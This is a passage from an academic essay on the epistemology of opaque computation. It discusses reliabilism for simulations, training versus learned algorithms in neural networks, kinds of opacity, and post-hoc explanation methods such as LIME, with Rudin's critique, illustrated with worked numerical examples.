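Creel uses the case to show why scientists need structural transparency, and the scientists involved had to examine the code to correct the problem. But they noticed the problem by comparing outputs, which doesn't require seeing the code. Comparison also has weaknesses, since a mismatch shows that at least one program is wrong but not which, and two programs with the same mistake may produce no mismatch.

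Symons and Horner give an example of a fault that would be harder to recognise as a fault. The program nbody6 simulates stars moving under one another's gravity. Its code is about 30,000 lines long and combines numbers stored to different precision in some 10,000 places. Removing this mixing changes the results, although the algorithm stays the same. They also cite a study by Les Hatton of about 15 scientific programs, each at least 50,000 lines long, whose results were accurate to one significant digit at most. A program with that accuracy could give the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 only as "about 5,000".

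Knowing the algorithm is still useful because it helps people decide what to test. Suppose a simulation uses a method whose error should fall to a quarter whenever the modeller halves the grid spacing. On a problem with a known solution, errors of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.005 on three grids, each with half the spacing of the last, would fit the method. If the errors were 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, the results would still be approaching the right answer. Someone who looked only at the final figures might be satisfied, but someone who knew the algorithm would suspect a mistake in the code.

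Hardware can fail even if the code is perfect. Creel's example is a telescope that hangs from a balloon high in the atmosphere and measures the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays strike its electronics and flip bits, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal such an error, because neither contains it. The teams therefore use circuits that are more resistant to cosmic rays and can detect and repair many of the flips.

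A simple way to detect a flipped bit is to record whether a number has an even or odd count of 1s in binary. For example, 5,050 has eight 1s. If a cosmic ray flips the last bit, the number becomes 5,051, which has nine, so the machine can detect the change. Two flips would go undetected because the count would still be even. To repair errors, a machine can keep three copies of each number and use the majority value. These safeguards work just as well when nobody knows what the numbers represent.

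Errors can also enter with the data. Creel mentions programs that estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, partly from the number of earlier arrests. If the police arrest one group more often than another for the same behaviour, the scores will be skewed even though the program works as intended. To discover this, people need to know how the data were collected.

### Trusting a reliable process

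Durán and Formanek think scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though nobody can survey its steps. Most people who trust a calculator likewise couldn't say how it finds a square root. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to making espresso. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make a good one tomorrow, but a good cup that a bad machine made by luck gives no such assurance.

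They name four sources of reliability. The strongest is verification and validation, because it relies on mathematics and measurement. For them, verification includes tests of the numerical methods, the software on particular machines, and the input and output of particular runs.

A result is also easier to trust if it is robust, meaning that models with different structures produce it, because it is then less likely to be an artifact of any one of them. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and their contacts, and one that divided the population among the squares of a grid. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which is good evidence that the timing doesn't depend on how each model represents contacts. The epidemic infected a larger share of the population in the grid model, by 5 to 10%, because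 that model assumed that people mix evenly. However, both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in those.

Durán and Formanek's remaining sources are expert knowledge and the history of earlier successes and failures, which teaches programmers which techniques work. Experts choose a model's assumptions and judge whether its results fall within a plausible range. Durán and Formanek consider expertise a rather weak source by itself, yet they say it plays a larger part than validation in climate science, because data are scarce. So people have to rely most on a weak source where they have the least data to check it against. Experts who trust a result because it is close to what they expected may also overlook an error that happened to produce it.

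Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and argues that reliability requires more than a good score. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals in about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as evidence that the original result wasn't due to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples. Durán still considers the network unreliable because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only faces.

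Durán therefore looks at three types of evidence: the program's technical performance, how well it incorporates established scientific knowledge, and whether its results survive debate among scientists. The network does well only on the first, so Durán's theory doesn't imply that people should believe it. But the theory is more complicated than Goldman's, because scientists must judge whether a program's approach makes sense as well as how often it is right.

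Debate among scientists, rather than the program itself, can also be the reason to believe a result. A system called BenevolentAI searched biomedical data and suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses, and further laboratory tests followed. If doctors believe in a drug because of such tests, the program doesn't need to be reliable, as long as it suggests candidates worth testing.

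### When something goes wrong

Creel accepts that a program's record of success matters in evaluating it, but denies that it can replace transparency, because scientists also want to explain results and detect artifacts. A reliabilist can admit that a reliable program may explain nothing, because reliabilism is about when people are justified in believing a result, and they can be justified without understanding it. Artifacts are a more serious problem for the reliabilist, because a record of a program's failures may not show what caused them.

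*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) gives an example. Astronomers use simulations of hot, magnetised gas to interpret observations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. None of the simulations matches all the observations. The simulated physics may be incomplete, the astronomers may have measured or applied one of the observational tests incorrectly, or numerical errors may have made a prediction wrong. Astronomers can't tell which, because they can't trace how each assumption affects the output. The same opacity causes much less trouble for the black hole in the galaxy M87, where a clear class of simulations does fit the observations. Doboszewski and Elder generally defend the use of opaque methods, but they conclude that scientists should examine the inner workings of these simulations.

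Humphreys raised a different problem, which Durán acknowledges: a program may rarely be wrong and yet make a few errors that are very serious. Suppose a program that recommends drug doses gives a fatal recommendation once in every 2,000 cases. The chance that 3,000 random tests would include none of these is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{3000} \approx 0.22,$$

or more than one in five. Hospitals could demand a lower failure rate for fatal errors than for harmless ones, but they would then need many more tests, or some other way to find the dangerous cases. If they knew the algorithm, they might be able to work out which patients were at risk.

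### New conditions

A good track record may not carry over to new circumstances. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally.

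Doboszewski and Elder report a similar case in cosmology, where researchers trained a model on galaxies from a large set of simulated universes. From a single galaxy, the model could estimate how much matter was in the universe it came from to within about 10%. But a model trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. Because the model was opaque, the researchers couldn't easily establish what it had learned or why it failed.

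Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for relying on opaque methods despite this danger. The training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and scientists should keep track of biases that their choices introduce. Before using a method in an area where other methods have already given results, they should test it there. If they use it outside such areas, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

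A search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope shows how this can work. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train an image classifier. The classifier then picked out 2,487 more possible trails, and scientists who examined them confirmed 1,701, or 68%. The classifier isn't very reliable by itself, since nearly a third of its finds were wrong or unconfirmed, but it is reliable when combined with the scientists' check. However, the scientists checked only what the classifier had picked out, so their check doesn't show how many trails it missed.

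The condition about independent methods is the hardest to satisfy. For example, a technique called PRIMO sharpens the image of the black hole in M87 by filling gaps in the telescope data with patterns learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots. Its images therefore depend on the simulations, so any agreement between the two is not independent evidence that the simulations are right.

### How much looking inside reliability requires

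Durán presents computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency, but several of its sources of reliability seem to depend on someone examining how the model works. Programmers have to read code to verify it. Scientists have to know how two models work to tell whether the models' agreement means anything. The kinds of evidence Durán lists for machine learning include how programmers designed a system and dealt with its kludges.

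A reliabilist can reply that this only requires inspecting parts, not surveying the whole trace, which couldn't be done for climate models. The reply is sound, but it means that reliabilism depends on some transparency and can't fully replace it.

The methods used to check a model also need checking. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of segregation that starts from a random arrangement of people. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, the results aren't trustworthy, so that program has to be reliable too, as does any method used to test it. Durán and Formanek ask where this chain ends and say that they can't answer. The same problem arises outside computing, for example when someone checks a thermometer with another thermometer. It shows that a belief in a program's reliability needs reasons of its own.

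Durán also argues that inspection can't justify a result, because defending an output by appealing to the functions that computed it would be circular. This objection applies if a person merely repeats what the program did, but not if she compares the program with an independent standard. For example, someone who uses arithmetic to check the addition 253 + 23 can discover that the machine stored 20 instead of 276.

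In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) distinguishes two things scientists want from their methods. *Tracking* means that a method conforms to the field's standards, and *tracing* means that scientists can tell, in the field's own terms, how it reached its result. Reliabilism appears to offer tracking without tracing, but Ratti's example of a *shortcut* shows how difficult it can be to establish one without the other. A network may classify medical images as showing cancer or not, with high accuracy, by using non-medical information accidentally left in them.

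If the test images contain the same accidental information, the network's track record will be excellent. Images from another hospital might expose the shortcut, but only if someone tests the network on them, and perhaps only after it has begun to misdiagnose patients there. A person who knew what the network was responding to could predict these mistakes beforehand.

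## Learned models: a known training procedure and an unknown learned algorithm

A hospital that wants to know what its cancer network responds to could ask the engineers for the network's algorithm, and they might send a hundred lines of training code. The engineers would understand this code completely, but it would only describe how they trained the network, not how the trained network tells one image from another.

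Creel notes that a machine learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns, and that "functional transparency" can refer to either. People write the *training procedure* but not the *learned algorithm*, which is whatever procedure the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs.

### One training step

Suppose a taxi firm charges 2 euros per kilometre and 1 euro per minute of waiting. Someone who doesn't know these prices trains a single artificial neuron to predict fares from past rides. The neuron multiplies the distance by one weight and the waiting time by another, and adds the results. (Most neurons also have a constant and a fixed function such as ReLU, but this one doesn't need them.) The weights start at 1 and 0. The first ride was 3 kilometres long with 2 minutes of waiting, and it cost 8 euros. The neuron predicts

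$$3 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 = 3,$$

which is 5 euros too low.

Training then adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The usual rule is gradient descent, which Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, write in essentially this form:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \epsilon \times (\text{slope of the loss with respect to } w)$$

The *loss* measures how wrong the prediction is. Here it is the squared error, 25. The slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight increased, and ε is the learning rate, a small number that the engineer chooses. For this neuron each slope is −2 times the error times the input, so it is −2 × 5 × 3 = −30 for the distance weight and −2 × 5 × 2 = −20 for the waiting weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weights are

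$$1 + 0.01 \times 30 = 1.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 + 0.01 \times 20 = 0.2.$$

The neuron now predicts 4.3 euros for the same ride, and the error has fallen from 5 euros to 3.70.

If the neuron trained on this ride alone, its weights would settle at about 2.15 and 0.77. These give the right fare for the ride but the wrong prices, and for a ride of 1 kilometre with 5 minutes of waiting the neuron would predict 6 euros instead of 7. Training repeatedly on both rides brings the weights to 2 and 1, and anyone can then read the firm's prices from them. Training alone doesn't make a model opaque, since here the learned algorithm is even easier to state than the training procedure.

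### After a million steps

Networks with many layers learn by the same rule. The slopes take longer to calculate because a weight in an early layer affects the output through all the later ones, but students in a first machine learning course often write the code themselves, as Duede and Davey (2024) mention in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They apply Creel's categories to deep networks and conclude that the training procedure is transparent both as an algorithm and as code, while the trained network is transparent in neither way.

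A network with a million weights that trains for a million steps goes through a trillion weight changes. Each follows from the same rule as the change from 1 to 1.3, and engineers could in principle log them all. They can also read every weight when training ends. But as with Creel's small image classifier, people who can trace every neuron's response may still lack functional transparency for what the network has learned. For instance, they wouldn't know why another network might classify the same images differently.

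Duede and Davey illustrate the difference with the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken's program checked 1,834 cases by a method that they understood and could have applied themselves, given enough time. Suppose mathematicians had instead trained a network to recognise whether four colours are enough, and it never made a mistake in testing. If it approved all 1,834 cases, they could say which case it was working on at any moment, but not how it was evaluating that case. Duede and Davey argue that the program did the mathematicians' reasoning for them and the network didn't, so the network's answers would give them evidence for the theorem but not mathematical knowledge of it. If the network could output a proof, a transparent proof-checker would solve this problem, even though the network would remain just as opaque.

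### Opaque training and opaque results

Stein and Raidl use *prediction opacity* for not knowing which patterns a trained network relies on, and *learning opacity* for not understanding how its weights develop during training. They argue that learning opacity persists even when researchers have the code, the data and all the settings, because training is a complex system in the same sense as the weather or an ecosystem.

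One reason is that the weights affect each other's training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another, and has to learn to turn 1 into 6. If both weights start at 1, gradient descent brings both to about 2.45. If they start at 3 and 1, they end at about 3.3 and 1.8. The product is 6 in both cases, so the two networks compute the same function with different weights. During training, the change in each weight depends on the size of the other, which is also changing. In a large network, it can depend on all the other weights.

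Training can also be very sensitive to the initial weights and the data. Stein and Raidl describe a network that learned its task when researchers drew the initial weights in one way but failed when they drew them in another. In a different study, an imperceptible change to one training image altered a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. An expert comparing the two sets of training data wouldn't have expected the predictions to differ.

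Stein and Raidl are too pessimistic when they infer that some opacity may be irreducible, and that hoping to reduce it, other than by building interpretable models from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". Researchers can sometimes explain quite simply why training is sensitive to how a network starts. If every layer initially shrinks its signals to 70% of their size, for example, only about 0.002% is left after 30 layers, and the network will hardly learn. More importantly, a trained network's weights no longer change, so someone could work out what they do without knowing how training produced them.

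The computer scientist Anders Søgaard, whose definition of training opacity Stein and Raidl quote, argues for keeping the two questions apart. He calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts can't say, from inspecting it, why in general it produces a given output from a given input. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how in general its training data led to its weights. Suppose an engineer draws random weights for a new network, and they happen to match those of a network trained on a million images. The two networks are identical, so they must be equally inference-opaque, but only one has a training history.

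Søgaard then asks which properties of neural networks are sufficient for each kind of opacity. He considers five: networks are large, they work with continuous quantities, they are nonlinear, their internal units have no assigned meaning, and they learn from small batches of data in a particular order. To test each property, he takes a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a short flowchart of yes-or-no questions, adds the property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque.

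Large size is sufficient for inference opacity, because nobody can take in a flowchart with a million questions. It isn't sufficient for training opacity, because in some very large models each number is a simple statistic that anyone can calculate from the data. Learning in a particular order is sufficient for training opacity, unless the procedure is certain to reach the same result in any order. It isn't sufficient for inference opacity. Søgaard finds the other three properties sufficient for neither. For example, a tax only on income above a threshold is nonlinear, but most taxpayers can follow it.

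By Søgaard's reasoning, even a network with two weights can be training-opaque, because a long series of examples in random order has shaped each weight and engineers don't usually record the order. But they could keep a log, so part of this opacity is only a missing record. Large size also doesn't always make a model opaque. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can replace a table listing the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* for a million values of *n*.

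Søgaard also suggests, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. This seems wrong for networks that feed their output back in as input. A small network could compute one step of the Game of Life for each square, and running it a thousand times would produce histories that nobody can explain. Inference-opacity therefore depends on the number of steps as well as the number of weights.

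### Internal states that match no familiar concept

Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, locate the difficulty in representations. In a passage that Ratti quotes, they describe opaque representations as having features that "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and ask whether people might never be able to know some of these features. According to Ratti, Humphreys regarded the representations in deep networks as implicit and distributed. They are implicit because people have to work out what they refer to, often without knowing how. They are distributed because many units together represent each feature, and each unit helps to represent many features.

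Suppose a network that calculates the taxi fares has two internal units. One computes the kilometres plus the minutes, and the other computes the kilometres minus the minutes. The network multiplies the sum by 1.5 and the difference by 0.5, then adds the results. For 3 kilometres and 2 minutes, the units hold 5 and 1, and the output is 7.5 + 0.5 = 8 euros, which is the correct fare. The network is right for every ride, but kilometres minus minutes is not a quantity taxi drivers have a word for, and neither unit represents the distance, which is half the sum of the two units' values.

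A person could check this network's few steps in a minute and still find its units strange until they noticed that the two units together contain the distance and the time. Representational opacity is a serious problem when a network has thousands of such units and nobody knows which combinations to look for, or when the combinations that matter don't match any human concept.

In the single-neuron example, by contrast, each weight represented a price. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) argues that scientists have no general reason to read deep networks this way. They know what the input and output numbers stand for and can inspect everything in between, but they aren't entitled to assume that particular units or weights represent particular parts of the world. The paper compares deep networks to highly idealised models, such as those that represent a fluid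 as particles hopping around a grid. Someone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about what real fluids are made of.

Some internal states do match human concepts. *Throwing light on black boxes* discusses networks that, without being instructed to, developed internal states that people interpret as visual categories, apparently because these were useful steps towards the task. Representational opacity is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers have to investigate it in each network. A contributor to Communications of the ACM denies that deep learning is a black box, calling it a "number-crunching white box" whose results people can't force into their familiar concepts. This description fits process transparency without functional transparency.

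### What the network learned about the world

The philosopher Florian Boge's concepts of h-opacity and w-opacity partly overlap with these distinctions. Boge defines *h-opacity* (for "how") as opacity about how a network changes its function in response to data, which is close to Søgaard's training opacity. *W-opacity* (for "what") is opacity about what the network has learned, meaning the features of the data that make its predictions successful. Boge thinks simulations have no counterpart to w-opacity, because modellers begin by deciding which features of the world to represent, whereas a network may discover useful features that nobody has thought of.

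Boge treats h-opacity and w-opacity as independent because researchers can investigate either without the other. One team studied h-opacity by measuring how much information a network's layers carried about its input and its target output during training. Their data were points on a sphere, and it didn't matter what the points stood for. Another team studied w-opacity using simulated collisions that might contain a new particle. They adjusted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped to separate signal from background. In one version of the experiment, the network could then only guess, so the team could conclude without examining its weights that it had been relying on the mass.

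The physicists didn't learn how the network computed the mass from the measurements, so removing w-opacity doesn't necessarily bring functional transparency. It may still be enough for some scientific purposes. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* discusses the common assumption that a model can help people understand something only if they understand the model. It also discusses Emily Sullivan's view that understanding a phenomenon doesn't require a simple or transparent model. The collision experiment gives Sullivan some support, since the physicists found out which property mattered. But they knew which properties to test because they had simulated the particle themselves. Boge worries that researchers might not know what to remove from the data when a discovery is of a kind that no theory predicts.

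### Whether a short statement must exist

A trained network may not have a learned algorithm that people could find and state. Creel sometimes puts the word "algorithm" in quotation marks when it refers to what a network has learned.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suspect that what many networks learn can't be stated briefly. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define and train a network that recognises objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They compare noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can't lose. Despite a long history of instructional books on Go, nobody has found a short set of rules that comes close to the best play. They think Go has a long tail of useful rules, so a player who knew any small number of them would still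 improve a good deal by learning the rest.

They trace this to the world that networks learn about. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a system that uses them has to store them. A network that had memorized a million coin tosses would also have to store them. Fewer than one in a thousand such sequences has a description more than ten binary digits shorter than the sequence itself, because there are too few short descriptions for all the sequences.

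A short description of a model is not enough for functional transparency. People must also be able to reason with the description, or at least run it, in much less time than the original computation took. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Those rules, the training code and the random seed would in principle fix every weight, so the network does have a short description, but nobody can use it to explain a move without repeating the training. Perfect play in Go also has a short description, which is to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer could ever carry it out.

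There is also evidence that networks often find compact solutions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses *grokking*, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to give right answers to new ones. Measures of the network's complexity usually fall at the same time. Adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2, involves 144 possible sums. A network that had only memorised 100 of them would have no basis for answering the other 44, so one that got all 44 right would almost certainly have learned some regularity.

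A network can also be simpler than its size suggests. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers specify the state of all the neurons at any moment. The full table of connections has 25 million entries, but because of this restriction it can be rebuilt from 60,000.

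Neither case shows that a compact algorithm must be understandable. Sixty thousand numbers are still too many to take in, and a falling measure of complexity doesn't reveal what the network is doing. Lillicrap and Kording report that in 2019 researchers couldn't readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the compressed versions were no easier to understand. This shows only that the compression methods of the time produced nothing readable, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language that can describe such networks briefly. Whether a short description exists probably depends on the task, and researchers can find out for a given network only by examining it, as some have done with networks that do arithmetic.

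### Functional transparency without a short rule

The question is most pressing for large language models, networks that engineers train mainly to predict the next piece of a text. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) observes that researchers increasingly treat these models as objects of explanation, not just tools. A language model must store an enormous number of facts, such as those about balloons, so we shouldn't expect a short description of everything it does.

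A learned algorithm may be short even if the model stores a lot of data. For example, a program might look up telephone numbers in a list of a million names in alphabetical order. It compares the target name with the middle one, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats, which takes about 20 comparisons. A person who knows this procedure has functional transparency without knowing any of the numbers. Similarly, people might learn how a language model retrieves facts without being able to list them. But the algorithm is harder to separate from the data in a network, because the same weights may both store facts and help retrieve them, whereas a programmer keeps the list in a separate file.

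Schliesser points out that not knowing the learned algorithm can make disasters harder to investigate. When a language model contributes to one, investigators may be unable to establish which instructions or internal states led to its output, and Schliesser notes that language models have no equivalent of an aeroplane's flight recorder. However, better records might not solve this problem. If a company stored the input, the weights and the random choices, investigators could in principle repeat the run and record every number in it, but they still might not know what the numbers meant.

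If even the procedure can't be stated briefly, people can settle for rules that cover part of what a network does, such as how it adds two numbers, or for rules that are only approximately right. Søgaard compares an approximate account to a summary of a long book, which has to leave out more the shorter it gets. If many of the rules each apply to only a few cases, an accurate account could need a very large number of them. Suppose ten rules predict a network's answers with 20% errors, and every tenfold increase in the number of rules halves the errors. Reducing the errors to 1.25% would take 100,000 rules. Ten rules might be enough to understand roughly how the network works, but a fault that affects one case in a hundred could easily be among the cases they get wrong.

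Lillicrap and Kording instead recommend understanding a network through its architecture, its training procedure and the goal of its training. This knowledge is more useful than a list of weights to someone who wants to build a better network, and it explains in general terms why a network trained on photographs can recognise balloons. It would help the hospital less, because the engineers could infer only that the cancer network might have learned to use accidental marks in the images, since training favours anything that reduces the loss. They could not tell from the training procedure whether it had.

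## Explanations that leave out the steps

The hospital could also test its cancer network without reading the weights. If the staff cover a mark in the corner of an image and the output changes from "cancer" to "no cancer", they know the mark affected the output. Computer scientists call an account based on such tests a *post-hoc explanation*, because a separate method produces it after the model has given its output. If such explanations could reveal the learned algorithm, people could have functional transparency without process transparency.

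### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the best-known methods. It works with any model that people can run, even if they can't inspect its internals.

Suppose a network labels a photograph "wolf". LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies, each with random patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy and records the probability of "wolf". Then it fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which each patch raises or lowers the probability by a fixed amount. For text, LIME removes words instead of greying out patches.

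Copies that are more like the original count for more. LIME looks for the weighted sum *g* that makes the following total as small as possible:

$$\sum_i e^{-D_i^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\big)^2$$

Here $f(z_i)$ is the model's output for copy number *i*, $D_i$ is the distance between that copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly a copy's importance falls with distance. The sum may use only a few patches or words, perhaps ten, so that people can understand it. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

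### A local rule for multiplication

Suppose an opaque model multiplies two numbers, so that $f = x_1 \times x_2$, but its user doesn't know this. Given 2 and 3, it returns 6. The user applies a version of LIME that changes the numbers slightly instead of removing them. If the first number changes by *a* and the second by *b*, the output is

$$(2 + a)(3 + b) = 6 + 3a + 2b + ab.$$

When *a* and *b* are both small, *ab* is tiny, so the best linear model near this input is

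$$g = 6 + 3(x_1 - 2) + 2(x_2 - 3).$$

For 2.1 and 3.1 it gives 6.5, and the true product is 6.51. For 4 and 6 it gives 18 instead of 24, because *ab* is now 2 × 3 = 6. This error would barely affect the fit, because with σ set to 1, a sample at (4, 6) would have about two millionths the weight of one at (2, 3).

The error is *ab*, so it is zero whenever only one number changes. For 2 and 300, both the model and the linear rule give 600. A user who varied one input at a time could therefore test the rule over a wide range and never find a mistake.

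The rule also doesn't show that the model multiplies, because a model that computed $3x_1 + 2x_2 - 6$ would get the same explanation. The user could learn more by explaining several outputs. At (5, 1) the weights are 1 and 5, and at (4, 7) they are 7 and 4, so the user might notice that each number's weight equals the other number, and guess that the model multiplies. But the user would still know only the input-output function, not how the model computes it, which could be by repeated addition or by adding logarithms.

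The explanation also depends on how the user varies the input. If removing a number means replacing it with 0, the output is 6 when both numbers are present and 0 otherwise. The linear model that best fits these four cases, counted equally, gives each number a weight of 3. The two numbers therefore matter equally when the user removes them, although the first matters more when the changes are small. Both results are correct, but someone who sees only the weights may not know whether they describe small changes or removals.

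LIME's explanations also depend partly on chance, because it samples the variations at random. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty the sampling creates. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out other limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, since the colour is everywhere. And if a model's output curves sharply even close to the input, no linear rule will fit, although LIME can measure how bad the fit is and warn the user.

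### What LIME can expose

To check whether LIME picks out the right features, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that each decision used at most ten features. They therefore knew which features mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of them on average. This is encouraging, but people could understand these classifiers without LIME, and the result may not carry over to a large network.

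LIME also showed that a classifier had learned the wrong thing. The classifier was trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of the test messages right. But LIME's explanation for one message showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Ribeiro and colleagues trained another version after removing many of the accidental clues. It scored 88.6% on the original test and 69% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by the original test would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

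In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Answering the same questions a second time may account for some of the change, but probably not most of it.

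The hospital needs this sort of discovery. If LIME showed that the cancer network relied on a mark in the corner, the staff could reject the network without learning its algorithm. An explanation that didn't mention the mark would be less conclusive, because the mark might still matter in other images.

### Partial functional transparency

Creel presents LIME as a way to increase transparency without following a model's steps. A diagnostic network may use thousands of small factors. A doctor would find a list of all its calculations useless but can easily judge a list of three or four symptoms. Creel concludes that LIME provides a partial form of functional transparency, since it reveals "the parts of the algorithm used to make the particular decision" rather than the whole algorithm. Humphreys's definition can't explain why LIME is useful, because LIME doesn't let anyone inspect the model's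 steps.

Yet Creel also says that the diagnostic network never builds a linear model, and that LIME "wraps an ersatz explanation around the true functioning of the program". It is hard to see how a rule that the network never uses could be part of its algorithm. In the multiplication example, the weights 3 and 2 describe how the output responds to small changes in the inputs, but the model never uses them as weights when it multiplies 2 by 3.

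LIME therefore doesn't reveal any part of the algorithm. It comes closer to providing what Creel calls high-level rules, but only for inputs near the one it explains. People who use it learn a local fact about the input-output function.

That fact can still help with some of the tasks for which people wanted functional transparency. Creel imagines that LIME lists toe injuries among the reasons for predicting short-sightedness. A doctor would immediately suspect an artifact, an accidental pattern in the data. But engineers would need more than the list to repair the network.

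### Explanations that must be wrong

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should stop calling such accounts explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that they "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it.

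This argument is strongest against explanations of a whole model, since LIME can measure how well its explanation fits the model near a particular input. But an explanation can match a model's outputs without describing its steps. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 always gives the same answer as a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one by one, but it leaves out those additions.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race made a difference even after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that the program depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If its scores change more between the ages of 20 and 25 than between 50 and 55, a linear model will estimate the effect of age incorrectly. Because age and race are correlated in the data, race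 may then appear to account for part of the error. Rudin concludes that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

LIME has an advantage over ProPublica's analysis because it can change one input and hold the others fixed. ProPublica studied the scores of real people, whose ages, records and races it could not vary separately. But LIME's altered inputs may look unlike any real case, and a program could follow one rule for realistic inputs and another for strange ones. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites researchers who hid a classifier's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, a related method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features.

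Explanations can also leave out too much to be useful. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one explaining the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look almost the same because both highlight the dog's outline. The maps show which pixels are important, but not what the network does with them.

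Rudin suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" and using readable models for important decisions. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. The simpler model would also reduce clerical mistakes. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error.

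A three-rule model provides both process and functional transparency, so when such a model is accurate enough, Rudin's advice is hard to fault. The evidence for this advice comes mainly from data in which every input is meaningful on its own, such as a person's age. Rudin accepts that deep networks perform much better on photographs, though researchers can make some of these networks partly interpretable.

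### The ideal gas defence

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher defends post-hoc explanations such as LIME's linear models. He grants that these models compute something different from the networks they explain, and that their predictions sometimes differ too. But he argues that people could still gain much understanding from them, because scientists often learn from false models.

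The ideal gas law is a familiar case:

$$PV = nRT$$

The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure *P* and volume *V* to its amount *n* and temperature *T*, with *R* a constant. In the model behind it, molecules take up almost no space and never attract one another. Real molecules don't behave this way, but the difference hardly matters at low pressures and high temperatures. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealizations*.

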